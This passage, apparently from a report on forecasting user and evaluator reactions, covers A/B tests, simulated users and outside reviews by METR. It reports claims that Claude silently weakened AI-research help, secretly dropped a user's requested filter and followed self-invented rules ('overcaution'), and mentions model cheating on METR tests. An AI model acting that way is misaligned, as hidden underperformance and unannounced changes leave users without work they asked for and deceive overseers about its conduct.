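She now has to wonder about every mistake, although most of them are ordinary. If the model always announces the limit, and she believes that it does, then a bad answer without a notice is just a mistake. She also knows when to try another tool. (Only the 0.03% comes from Anthropic. The other figures are invented.)

People can also object to the practice without making an affected request. Somebody who uses Claude only for recipes may dislike the idea of a product pretending to do its best, just as a customer may avoid a shop that cheats other people. The number of people who object this way depends on how many hear about the policy and what they think of it, so a figure like 0.03% is almost no help in estimating that number.

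The two limits differed in more than concealment, so comparing them doesn't show how much concealment alone mattered. AI researchers are unusually well placed to start an argument about AI online, and a limit on building AI models invites the suspicion that a company is holding back its competitors. Several critics raised this point, including Jeremy Howard, who heads a research group called Fast AI. He complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while hindering others. Making the limit visible didn't address that objection. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limit altogether. Still, many critics objected specifically to the secrecy, which Anthropic ended.

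It is also unclear how much the reaction surprised Anthropic. The company admitted that it had made a bad decision, but did not say that it had failed to predict the reaction. Its quick reversal suggests that it underestimated the objections, but it may have expected some anger and thought it worth the risk.

### Overcaution or sabotage

The hidden limit lasted only days, but it seems to have affected how users interpreted Claude's mistakes months later. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude tried to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Others soon made similar complaints. Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating company, said that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin colour and had spoiled a tool for estimating people's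 IQ. In the exchange Kozloski published, Claude apparently agreed to add a racial filter, then removed it without telling him.

Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He said that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made up during a long task. He said users could ask Claude to review and remove these rules, and that Anthropic was trying to reduce the problem in future models. He also said that Anthropic no longer weakened answers about AI research while the model was in use, but that it had limited some AI research skills when it trained Fable 5.2, the current version. This left Fable 5.2 about as capable in those areas as an older model, Opus 5.5.

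The public evidence can't settle the dispute. *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German report by KIberblick, describes one of the more detailed complaints, from a developer called Astropulse. He compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He also had Gemini inspect his other projects, and said it found that Claude had deliberately chosen to slow down his tools. But this is one person's experience, and a single pair of training runs can differ for many reasons. A system asked to look for sabotage may also describe ordinary bad decisions as deliberate.

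A better test would give Claude the same programming problems many times, presenting them as AI research half the time and as something else the other half. Graders who didn't know how the problems had been presented could then compare the results. If Claude did worse only when the problems were presented as AI research, that would be evidence against Anthropic's account. If it did equally badly in both cases, a general weakness or rules of its own making would be a better explanation.

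Kozloski asked for a racial filter, didn't get it and wasn't told. For a user, it matters little in practice whether the cause was a company policy or a rule that Claude had invented. Many people might be glad that he didn't get the filter, but they could still want Claude to refuse openly.

Anthropic hasn't said how it expected users to react to overcaution, so their anger doesn't show that it made a wrong prediction. The reaction probably depended on what had happened in June. Screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card circulated during the dispute, and Arbus had to explain that they were out of date. Users who remembered the hidden limit had a reason to suspect intent when an instruction was dropped, which others might have taken for a bug. If Anthropic had tested the same behaviour on people who didn't know about the hidden limit, it could easily have underestimated how angry its regular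 users would be.

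## Which methods make the predictions better

The most useful way to compare forecasting methods is by how much new information about users each one provides. Anthropic, for example, could hardly have predicted by reasoning alone how much users' memory of a hidden limit would affect their later reactions.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Error it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
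| Imagining the user | What the team already believes | A guess | Minutes | Forgetting about users altogether |
| Asking users | Users' answers | What people say they know and want | Hours or days | Wrong beliefs about users' opinions and knowledge |
| A/B test | Behaviour of randomly assigned users | The measured effect of a change | A working version, weeks of waiting, some risk to users | Wrong forecasts of short-term behaviour |
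| Simulated users | A prompt and a language model | Imitated replies | Little computing, plus a check against people | Some overlooked problems |
| Scored forecasts | Written predictions and results | A record of who was right | Staff time and some embarrassment | Overconfidence and false memories |

### Imagining users and asking them

Most people expect to understand someone better if they put themselves in that person's place. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) asked 336 people whether telling people to do this would make them more accurate on various tests. About 68% thought it would, and 16% thought it would make them less accurate.

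They then ran 25 experiments. In some, participants judged strangers' emotions from photographs or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. In others, they predicted which films, jokes or activities a stranger or a romantic partner would like. Across all the experiments, people told to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than people not told to, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random perspective taker would do worse than a random person from the comparison group about 56% of the time. Accuracy was higher with the instruction in some experiments and lower in others, so the instruction may do little harm, but there is no sign that it helps overall.

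The marketing managers in Hattula's studies relied more on their own tastes when they imagined a consumer. The participants in Eyal's experiments relied slightly less on their own views, if anything, but replaced them with guesses that were no more accurate. The comparison groups were already trying to predict another person, so the exercise might still help a developer who would otherwise not think about users at all.

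In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining with asking. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. The couples had been together for ten years on average.

| What the predictor did first | Exact predictions (of 20) | Average error (scale points) | Exact predictions they thought they had made |
|---|---|---|---|
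| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Wrote about a day in the partner's life | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half of the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 1.15 and 1.21 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all of the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

Picking answers at random would have produced about three exact predictions. Five minutes of questions therefore did more than ten years of acquaintance, although even the people who had asked about everything got fewer than half exactly right. (The partners had discussed their opinions in words, without using the scale.)

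Asking questions made predictions better only for the statements that the couple had discussed. The statements in the study were chosen to be unrelated to each other, so a developer might be able to use answers about a product to predict more of the answers to related questions. Still, a team that interviews users about a chatbot's tone may not learn how they feel about warnings.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who had asked about every statement rated their confidence at 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.30 for people who had asked about none. A product manager may therefore feel sure about users without having spoken to any.

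Sharing someone's situation may also help. Eyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people guessed how others felt about emotional pictures. They guessed much more accurately when they saw the pictures themselves than when they watched the other person's face. A developer can share some of a user's situation by using her chatbot on a cheap phone while looking after a sick child, but unlike the user, she will know why it refuses a request.

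### Testing on real users

An A/B test can measure what people do, such as how many of them return, rather than what they say in interviews. The test assigns each person a version at random, so other influences should affect both groups about equally. If the difference between the groups is too large to be luck, the change being tested probably caused it.

Comparing users before and after a change is much less reliable. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from a property website. Over two weeks, a new version increased the click rate by 2.06% compared with the old version. Comparing the new version's second week with the old version's first week would have shown an increase of 11.38%.

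At Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues found that about a third of the tested ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no clear difference and a third made it worse. Each idea had been built because someone believed in it. *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021), from the clothing company Stitch Fix, collects even lower success rates reported by other companies, as does GrowthBook, which sells testing software. Kohavi gave a figure for Airbnb in an interview with AB Tasty, another software company.

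| Company or product | Ideas that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 33% | Kohavi and colleagues |
| Bing | 15% | GrowthBook |
| Booking.com | 10% | Stitch Fix |
| Netflix | 10% | Stitch Fix |
| Airbnb search | 8% (20 of 250) | AB Tasty |
| Google | As low as 3.9% | Stitch Fix |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. The Netflix number is the company's own impression, and GrowthBook gives 10% for Google's advertising business. Teams also tend to test the ideas they are least sure about, which lowers the success rate. Kohavi and colleagues think this bias is smaller than people assume, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below 50%. An idea that changes nothing counts as a failure, though it may do no harm. Testing can still be profitable when few ideas succeed, since Airbnb's 20 successes together raised bookings by 6%.

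Success rates measure how often ideas work, but not what their builders expected, since a team may knowingly try an idea that is unlikely to work. Kohavi and colleagues also report guesses made before a test of six designs for a house-search box. Of the 21 people who guessed which design would earn the most, three were right, about as many as would be expected by chance.

In another contest, Microsoft offered a polo shirt to anyone who could predict at least six of eight A/B tests. For each test, entrants had to say whether A won, B won or there was no clear difference. More than 200 people entered and nobody won a shirt. The average entrant got 2.3 right, fewer than the 2.7 expected from random guessing. Among 200 random guessers, about four would have won a shirt. But the organizers wanted to convince colleagues that they were bad at predicting tests, so the organizers may well have chosen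 tests with surprising results.

Some forecasts fail because they leave out how users will react. Microsoft's advertising staff estimated that three extra offers on the MSN home page would earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. A 12-day test on 5% of US visitors found that clicks and page views each fell by 0.35%. The lost clicks alone were worth more than the expected income, so Microsoft dropped the idea. The staff's income estimate may have been right, but it didn't account for the clicks lost by annoying users.

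An apparent success can also be luck, especially where most ideas fail. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. Typical tests would detect 80 of those 100. About 2.5% of the other 900 would also look like improvements by chance, which adds 22 or 23. About 22% of the apparent successes would be flukes, the figure GrowthBook gives for companies with a 10% success rate. A team with a surprisingly good result should repeat the test before concluding that it understands its users.

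### What an A/B test can miss

Companies often stop a test after days or weeks, but a user's opinion of a chatbot can change over months. Kohavi's team partly addressed this problem when it tested moving video advertisements from before the first video to after it. The team identified a group of users over two weeks and followed them for another six to see whether they returned, which it couldn't have learned from first-day satisfaction alone. The users' return rate rose by just over 2%, which didn't make up for showing less than half as many advertisements.

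A longer test doesn't help if the measure rewards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI judges new models in A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the models. A flattering chatbot could do well on all of these, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests. OpenAI then promised to hold back a model if other evidence of bad behaviour was strong enough, even when A/B results looked good. The company would still have to decide how much weight to give a tester's unease against thousands of thumbs-up ratings.

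OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. Volunteers may notice problems that ratings miss, but they are probably more enthusiastic about new technology than other users. Suppose 5% of users volunteer and 80% of them like a feature, compared with 50% of everyone else. Then 51.5% of all users like the feature, but the volunteers' feedback would suggest 80%. Adding more volunteers of the same kind would make the company more certain of that wrong estimate.

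Small tests also miss rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a test of 5,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of containing no such case. An A/B test also can't measure how people will react to a practice they don't know about. Users affected by Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research might have behaved as usual until they read about it.

It is usually better to test a change before releasing it to everyone. Kohavi and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Office website replaced a yes-or-no rating with a five-star one and lost over 80% of its responses. Microsoft took eight months to detect the problem, analyse it and replace the new version.

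### Simulated users

A developer who doesn't want to experiment on people can ask a language model to imitate them. She describes a person and a situation, shows the model a message or connects it to a chatbot, and records the model's replies. She repeats this with many descriptions and several versions of the product, then compares the results.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 70 survey experiments with 105,165 Americans. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would and compared its answers across the versions of each experiment. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions.

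A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects are the right size, and later work by the same researchers found that they were too large. A team could therefore use this method to choose between messages, but not to decide how many nurses to hire, because that depends on the size of the effect.

The method also works better on some subjects than others. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which language models predicted many outcomes of economic field experiments but did poorly where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

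Conversations are harder to simulate than survey answers because each reply affects the next. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The same AI system acted as the customer service agent throughout. It completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers, but did better with most of the general-purpose language models, reaching 77.8% with some of the best-known ones.

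The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Just 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and seldom blamed the agent when something went wrong. A team that tested a refusal on them could easily conclude that real users will take it calmly.

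Language models also rated conversations more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more humanlike than people did, and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, so newer models alone may not solve the problem. The human customers were also playing a role, and people who had really lost a booking might have been angrier.

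Simulation errors differ between groups of users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an AI agent's success rates with simulated users ranged from 0% to 100%. They had people in four countries do the same tasks with the same agent. For the last column below, they compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real users at each level of difficulty, then averaged the gaps.

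| Real users | Agent's success rate | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The tasks were spread evenly across six levels of difficulty, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50%. This is almost exactly the rate for speakers of Standard American English, but the simulation was off by nearly 12 points at a typical level. It underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on some easier ones, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

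Part of the gap may come from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed all five simulated attempts, but some of those failures were probably bad luck, and a sixth simulated attempt might have succeeded. This can't easily explain why the gap was so much larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whose tasks came from the same set. With those speakers aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded only 33.4% of the time.

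Simulated users also do badly at predicting when people will rely on an AI answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models with published results from 50 people. Each person had seen the start of an answer and decided whether to use it or look the answer up. On college mathematics, people used about 90% of confidently worded answers and about 15% of hesitant ones. One small model never used an answer, while another used nearly all of the confident ones and most of the hesitant ones.

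The best model in Wang and Hu's tests missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu used fairly small, freely available models, so the best current ones might do better.

*MirrorBench* (2026) describes a project in which simulators with detailed user profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for mathematics tutoring and writing documents. Training on real answers also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on the responses of about 400,000 people in 210 experiments. For studies it hadn't seen, its predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 26% better than the original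 model's.

A simulation can reflect its developer's assumptions, because the developer usually decides who the simulated users are and what they want. If the health team describes "a patient who values honest information", the simulated patient will probably accept an honest refusal. The team may then think it has confirmed its forecast, when it has only written its own preference into the prompt. Hewitt's method reduces this risk by using a representative range of people instead of the developer's idea of a typical user.

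Correcting the prompt is difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on what they had learned about real customers and tried them on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. A team can at least check how much its assumptions affect the results by having two members with opposite expectations write separate prompts. If each simulation produces the result its prompt writer expected, the results reflect the writers' assumptions more than users' behaviour.

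Developers can also combine simulated answers with real ones, as van Loon and Kanopka (2026) propose in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. People's answers determine the result, and the model's predictions help reduce random variation. If predicted and actual answers have a correlation of 0.5, a standard adjustment can remove about 0.5² = 25% of the variance, so 750 people give roughly the precision that 1,000 would give without it. If the predictions are useless, developers gain almost nothing, but the model's errors don't bias the result.

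### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

A team can't learn how good its own judgment is from any of these methods unless people write down their predictions beforehand. Each person should do this alone, before any discussion, so that averaging the predictions can cancel out some individual errors. They should predict the size of the effect and the probability that it will be large enough to justify a release.

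The Brier score measures the accuracy of such probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a feature an 80% chance of success scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.8² = 0.64 if it fails. The psychologists in Bowen's analysis, who predicted which published findings would hold up, averaged 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

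A team should also compare its prediction error with the error it would get by always predicting its own success rate. If a third of its ideas work, always answering 33% gives an average squared error of about 0.22. Giving every idea an 80% chance gives (1/3) × 0.04 + (2/3) × 0.64 = 0.44, which is twice as bad.

It takes many forecasts to learn who is accurate. Suppose one colleague is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions and another about 50%. Over 20 questions each, luck would typically shift the difference between their scores by about 16 points, more than the real gap of 10. Over 200 questions each, the shift would be about 5 points. Numerical forecasts contain more information than yes-or-no answers, so they can show differences in accuracy after fewer questions.

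Practice alone may not make people accurate. Kohavi and colleagues quote a manager at the lender Quicken Loans who had run tests for five years and estimated that he could guess the outcome correctly about 33% of the time. A record of his guesses would still be useful, because his company could see from it that his confidence was not a good reason to cancel a test. Some staff may resist keeping such a record. At Microsoft, some people saw experiments as a threat to their position, since the company paid them to know which features to build.

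OpenAI has publicly scored its forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. A company could do the same for users' reactions by publishing, say, the complaint rate it expects from a new safeguard.

### A plan for one refusal message

Suppose the health team wants to add a nurse's phone number to the message its chatbot shows when it declines a question. In its earlier trial, 70% of users stayed for a month with the old message and 75% with the new one. But each group had only 100 people, so the margin of error on the 5-point difference was about 12 points either way. The team needs a larger test. (All the figures in this plan are invented, apart from the statistical constants.)

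Before the test, the team shows the draft to a dozen people who have never seen the chatbot and asks what they think it means and what they would do next. The team also tries the message on simulated users to look for misreadings, but ignores how satisfied they seem. Then five team members separately write down their forecasts. On average, they expect the new message to raise the share of users who stay by 6 percentage points, and give it a 70% chance of meeting the release rule. The baseline for the first forecast is no change. The baseline for the second is a one-in-three chance, until the team has its own record to use.

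The main measure is the share of people who use the chatbot again in the fourth week after their first refusal. The team avoids thumbs-up ratings because people could give them to a soothing message that helped no one. It also asks 1,000 people in each group why the chatbot declined, to check that the phone number doesn't distract them from the reason.

The smallest gain that the team would be sorry to miss is 3 points, from 70% to 73%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

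n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point gain. With these numbers:

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1971) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,550

The test therefore needs about 7,100 people who receive a refusal. If one in four users receives one during enrollment, about 28,400 people must use the chatbot in that period. The team should assign people to a message at their first refusal and count only them. Counting all users would shrink the 3-point gain to 0.75 points, and the test would then need about 116,000 users.

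A sample of this size gives imprecise results for small subgroups. If a tenth of the participants are over 70, there will be about 355 of them in each group, and the margin of error for their result will be nearly 7 points. A team especially worried about older users should recruit more of them.

With 3,550 people in each group, a difference of about 2.1 points is statistically significant by the usual standard. The team agrees on the following rules before it starts, and doesn't stop early even if the first week looks good.

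| Result for the new message | Decision |
|---|---|
| Keeps at least 2.1 points more users, and understanding falls by less than 5 points | Release it, but leave 5% of users on the old message for six months to see whether the gain lasts |
| Keeps at least 2.1 points more users, but understanding falls by 5 points or more | Rewrite it and test again |
| Differs from the old message by less than 2.1 points | Keep the old message |
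| Loses at least 2.1 points more users | Keep the old message and interview people who left |

Suppose the new message keeps 71% of users and the old one keeps 70%, and the team stays with the old one. The team's average forecast missed by 5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 1. The team had given the new message a 70% chance of success, which scores 0.49 (lower is better), compared with 0.11 for the one-in-three baseline. A colleague who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.04, but it will take many more tests to learn whether she understands users or simply doubts every idea.

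## What this means for oversight by people outside the lab

Suppose a hospital wants to offer the health chatbot to its patients and asks an outside evaluator whether it is safe enough. The health team's records of how users behave won't help it much in predicting the verdict, because the evaluator has to decide whether the team has shown that the chatbot is safe enough, not just react to an answer as a user does.

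### How an evaluator differs from a user

An evaluator can agree that a system is safe and still reject the developer's argument because it doesn't offer enough evidence. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, because it found the evidence there inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

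Developers have to predict both whether an evaluator will accept their conclusion and whether she will find their evidence sufficient. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but did not find its evidence sufficient, so an Anthropic employee who had predicted that METR would agree with the company would have been only partly right.

Developers also need to know how an outside evaluator will score her tests. In June 2026, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the result was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider its test reliable for such long tasks. Someone who knew exactly what the model would do, but not which rule METR would use, could have been wrong about the result by a factor of 24.

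Evaluators often see much less than the developer does. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Developers who know what such documents leave out may overestimate how convincing the documents are. Suppose that a team's full evidence would satisfy 90% of evaluators, but the documents it submits would satisfy only 50%. With a bias weight of 0.5, the team would expect 70% to approve, midway between the two figures.

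Many evaluators judge the developer's argument as well as the system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, poses little risk. A reviewer could accept seven of the claims and still reject the conclusion because she doubts the other one. To predict her verdict, Anthropic would need to know which claim she will find weakest.

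### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic treats progress at twice the pace from before AI helped as an early warning that its models may start to improve themselves. SiliconANGLE reported that the company believed it hadn't reached this threshold, but was less confident than before.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read both the public and private versions of a report by Anthropic and found that they left different impressions. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of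 Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic had understated the acceleration, which might already have crossed the company's threshold. If an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is a little under one half. A reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily assume the estimate was 1.3.

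The same day, METR published a separate study of the acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. This estimate is for a later date than the August report and uses a different baseline, so it doesn't prove the report wrong. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

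None of this shows that Anthropic failed to predict METR's verdict, since it may have expected the criticism and still preferred its own wording. The private report shows that the company knew the speed-up might exceed 2, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's conclusions may also have been hard to predict, even for METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

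The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and saw a lot of internal data. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

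METR could still publish its main conclusions, including unwelcome ones, and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. In its favour, METR took no payment and controlled its own methods and conclusions. But it also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticized redactions. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

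### OpenAI and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, though some protections worked, such as the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. OpenAI answered the main criticisms in a statement to Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026).

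| Feature | What the Institute found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | No alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, despite explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take hours |
| Crisis referrals | ChatGPT missed more than one in four that testers thought necessary | Its own larger data show that under-18s saw more hotline information |
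| Study Hours, when chats start in a tutoring mode | Teens can easily leave the mode | This is deliberate, and follows advice from education experts and teens |
| Spotting teens who register as adults | Test accounts never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 | The system uses several signals and can take up to two weeks |

The Institute did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and took this as a sign that alerts depend on a teen's history rather than on how serious a message is. But those accounts had presumably also had time to finish linking, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation too. A tester could check which explanation is right by linking a new account, waiting two days, and only then mentioning suicide for the first time. An alert would support OpenAI's explanation. Testing more accounts immediately after setup would not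 help distinguish between the two.

Both sides could be right about crisis referrals. Suppose, using invented figures, that teens in crisis sent 1,000 messages before the launch and ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 80% of cases. If they sent 2,000 afterwards and it gave the number in 70%, referrals would rise from 800 to 1,400 even though ChatGPT had become worse at recognizing a crisis. To show whether this had happened, OpenAI would have to publish the share of crises in which ChatGPT gave a referral, rather than the total number.

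More testing can't resolve the dispute over Study Hours, because OpenAI and the Institute disagree about what the feature is for. OpenAI consulted teens and education experts and built a flexible feature, while the Institute judged it as a parental control. A developer can correctly predict what teens will accept and still get a bad review from an evaluator who thinks the feature should serve a different purpose.

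In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who take OpenAI's announcements at face value will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble. This is also a forecast of how other people will respond, and a survey of parents could check it.

OpenAI hasn't said what verdict it expected from Common Sense Media. It knew teens could leave Study Hours, so criticism of that may not have surprised it. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, but the funding evidently didn't guarantee a favorable review.

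### Advice that OpenAI took and declined

In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its researchers first retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to learn whether a malicious user could bring it up to what OpenAI calls "High" capability. METR (2025) reviewed their method and made 17 recommendations.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
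|---|---|---|
| Ways to bring out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as implemented. Its count probably differs from METR's because of METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model "High". The gpt-oss model card lists OpenAI's clarification of the criteria among the implemented recommendations. METR considered the request only partly addressed, because OpenAI had just said that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't show them to METR.

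The review improved the tests. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which measures how well a model finds mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier version had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

OpenAI also had plausible reasons for declining some advice. One recommendation was to leave ProtocolQA out of OpenAI's criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. The share of recommendations a developer adopts is therefore a crude measure of how seriously it takes its reviewers. The developer can also raise that share by limiting what reviewers may ask for. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and the review didn't cover whether it should release the model at all.

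### Designing a better review

Evaluators should choose their own questions, since a developer that chooses them can leave out the ones it expects to answer badly. Halfway through METR's work at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but the public still doesn't know how the computing power was divided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to an independent inquiry, because METR made its own assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If a company won't allow a question, the evaluator could at least publish the question and the refusal.

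Somebody should test what readers understand from a safety report when they have had no briefing. Experts overestimate how much others will understand, and people who find an explanation clear may still have misunderstood it. The August risk report is 186 pages long, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recommends it to readers with "a high tolerance for formal risk-decomposition prose". Even journalists who covered it differed about what mattered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that most coverage led with the misalignment rating and missed the most serious disclosure, an eleven-month gap in the safeguards against biological weapons.

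Anthropic could have tested the August report simply by showing its summary to 100 people outside the company and asking for their best guess of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. If most had guessed a factor of 1.3, the company would have known that its wording misled people, even though "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its central estimate. It would also have had to resist choosing readers who already follow the field, a preference similar to the one in the puzzle experiment, where people tended to prefer predictors who knew the solution.

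Before a review begins, developers should also write down the verdict they expect. Nobody published such a forecast in any of the cases above, so those cases don't show how well developers predict evaluators. Developers should forecast separately whether the reviewer will accept their conclusion and whether it will find their evidence adequate. Suppose Anthropic had given a 90% chance that METR would accept its conclusion in February, and a 60% chance that METR would find the evidence adequate. METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, so the squared errors would have been (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and 0.6² = 0.36, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Anthropic could have learned from this that it understood METR's views on risk better than METR's standard of proof.

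A third party should keep the forecast sealed until the review is over, so that it doesn't influence the evaluator. OpenAI could also give a third party its thresholds for "High" capability. If it had given them to METR before the tests, METR could have confirmed that OpenAI applied them unchanged.

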